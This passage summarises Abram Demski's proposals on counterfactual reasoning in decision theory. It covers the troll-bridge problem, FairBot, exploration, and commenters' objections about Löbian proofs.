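Demski's preferred theory adds restrictions that make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as the agent learns. Against FairBot, an agent that tried both moves would learn to expect 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Demski wants the agent to try uncertain actions only when the information seems valuable enough to justify it, because an agent forced to explore would eventually press even a button that destroys the world. The restrictions must also prevent a proof that crossing is bad from determining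 the counterfactual, or the agent would refuse to cross.

Demski had not found restrictions that do both. One idea was for the market to take bets on a payoff and refund them if the agent doesn't take the action. He wanted these bets to lose value only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up, not as soon as a proof against crossing appeared. In the comments he sketched a contract of this kind but conceded that it sounded like "a huge hack".

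A troll could also punish an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replied that no one would have a good reason to cross this troll's bridge, because the troll would blow it up for anyone who departed from evidential decision theory, and agents that followed the theory would not cross anyway.

A commenter proposed a troll that is harder to dismiss. It blows up the bridge when X, the system the agent uses to draw counterfactual conclusions, is inconsistent. If X is similar enough to ordinary logic, the Löbian argument works inside X and the agent refuses to cross. Demski answered that his X would be too weak for this argument because he placed so few constraints on counterfactuals. But he agreed that the concern was serious and that his account only makes crossing permissible. To call the refusal irrational, he would need rules for counterfactuals that exclude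 it, and he had none to propose.
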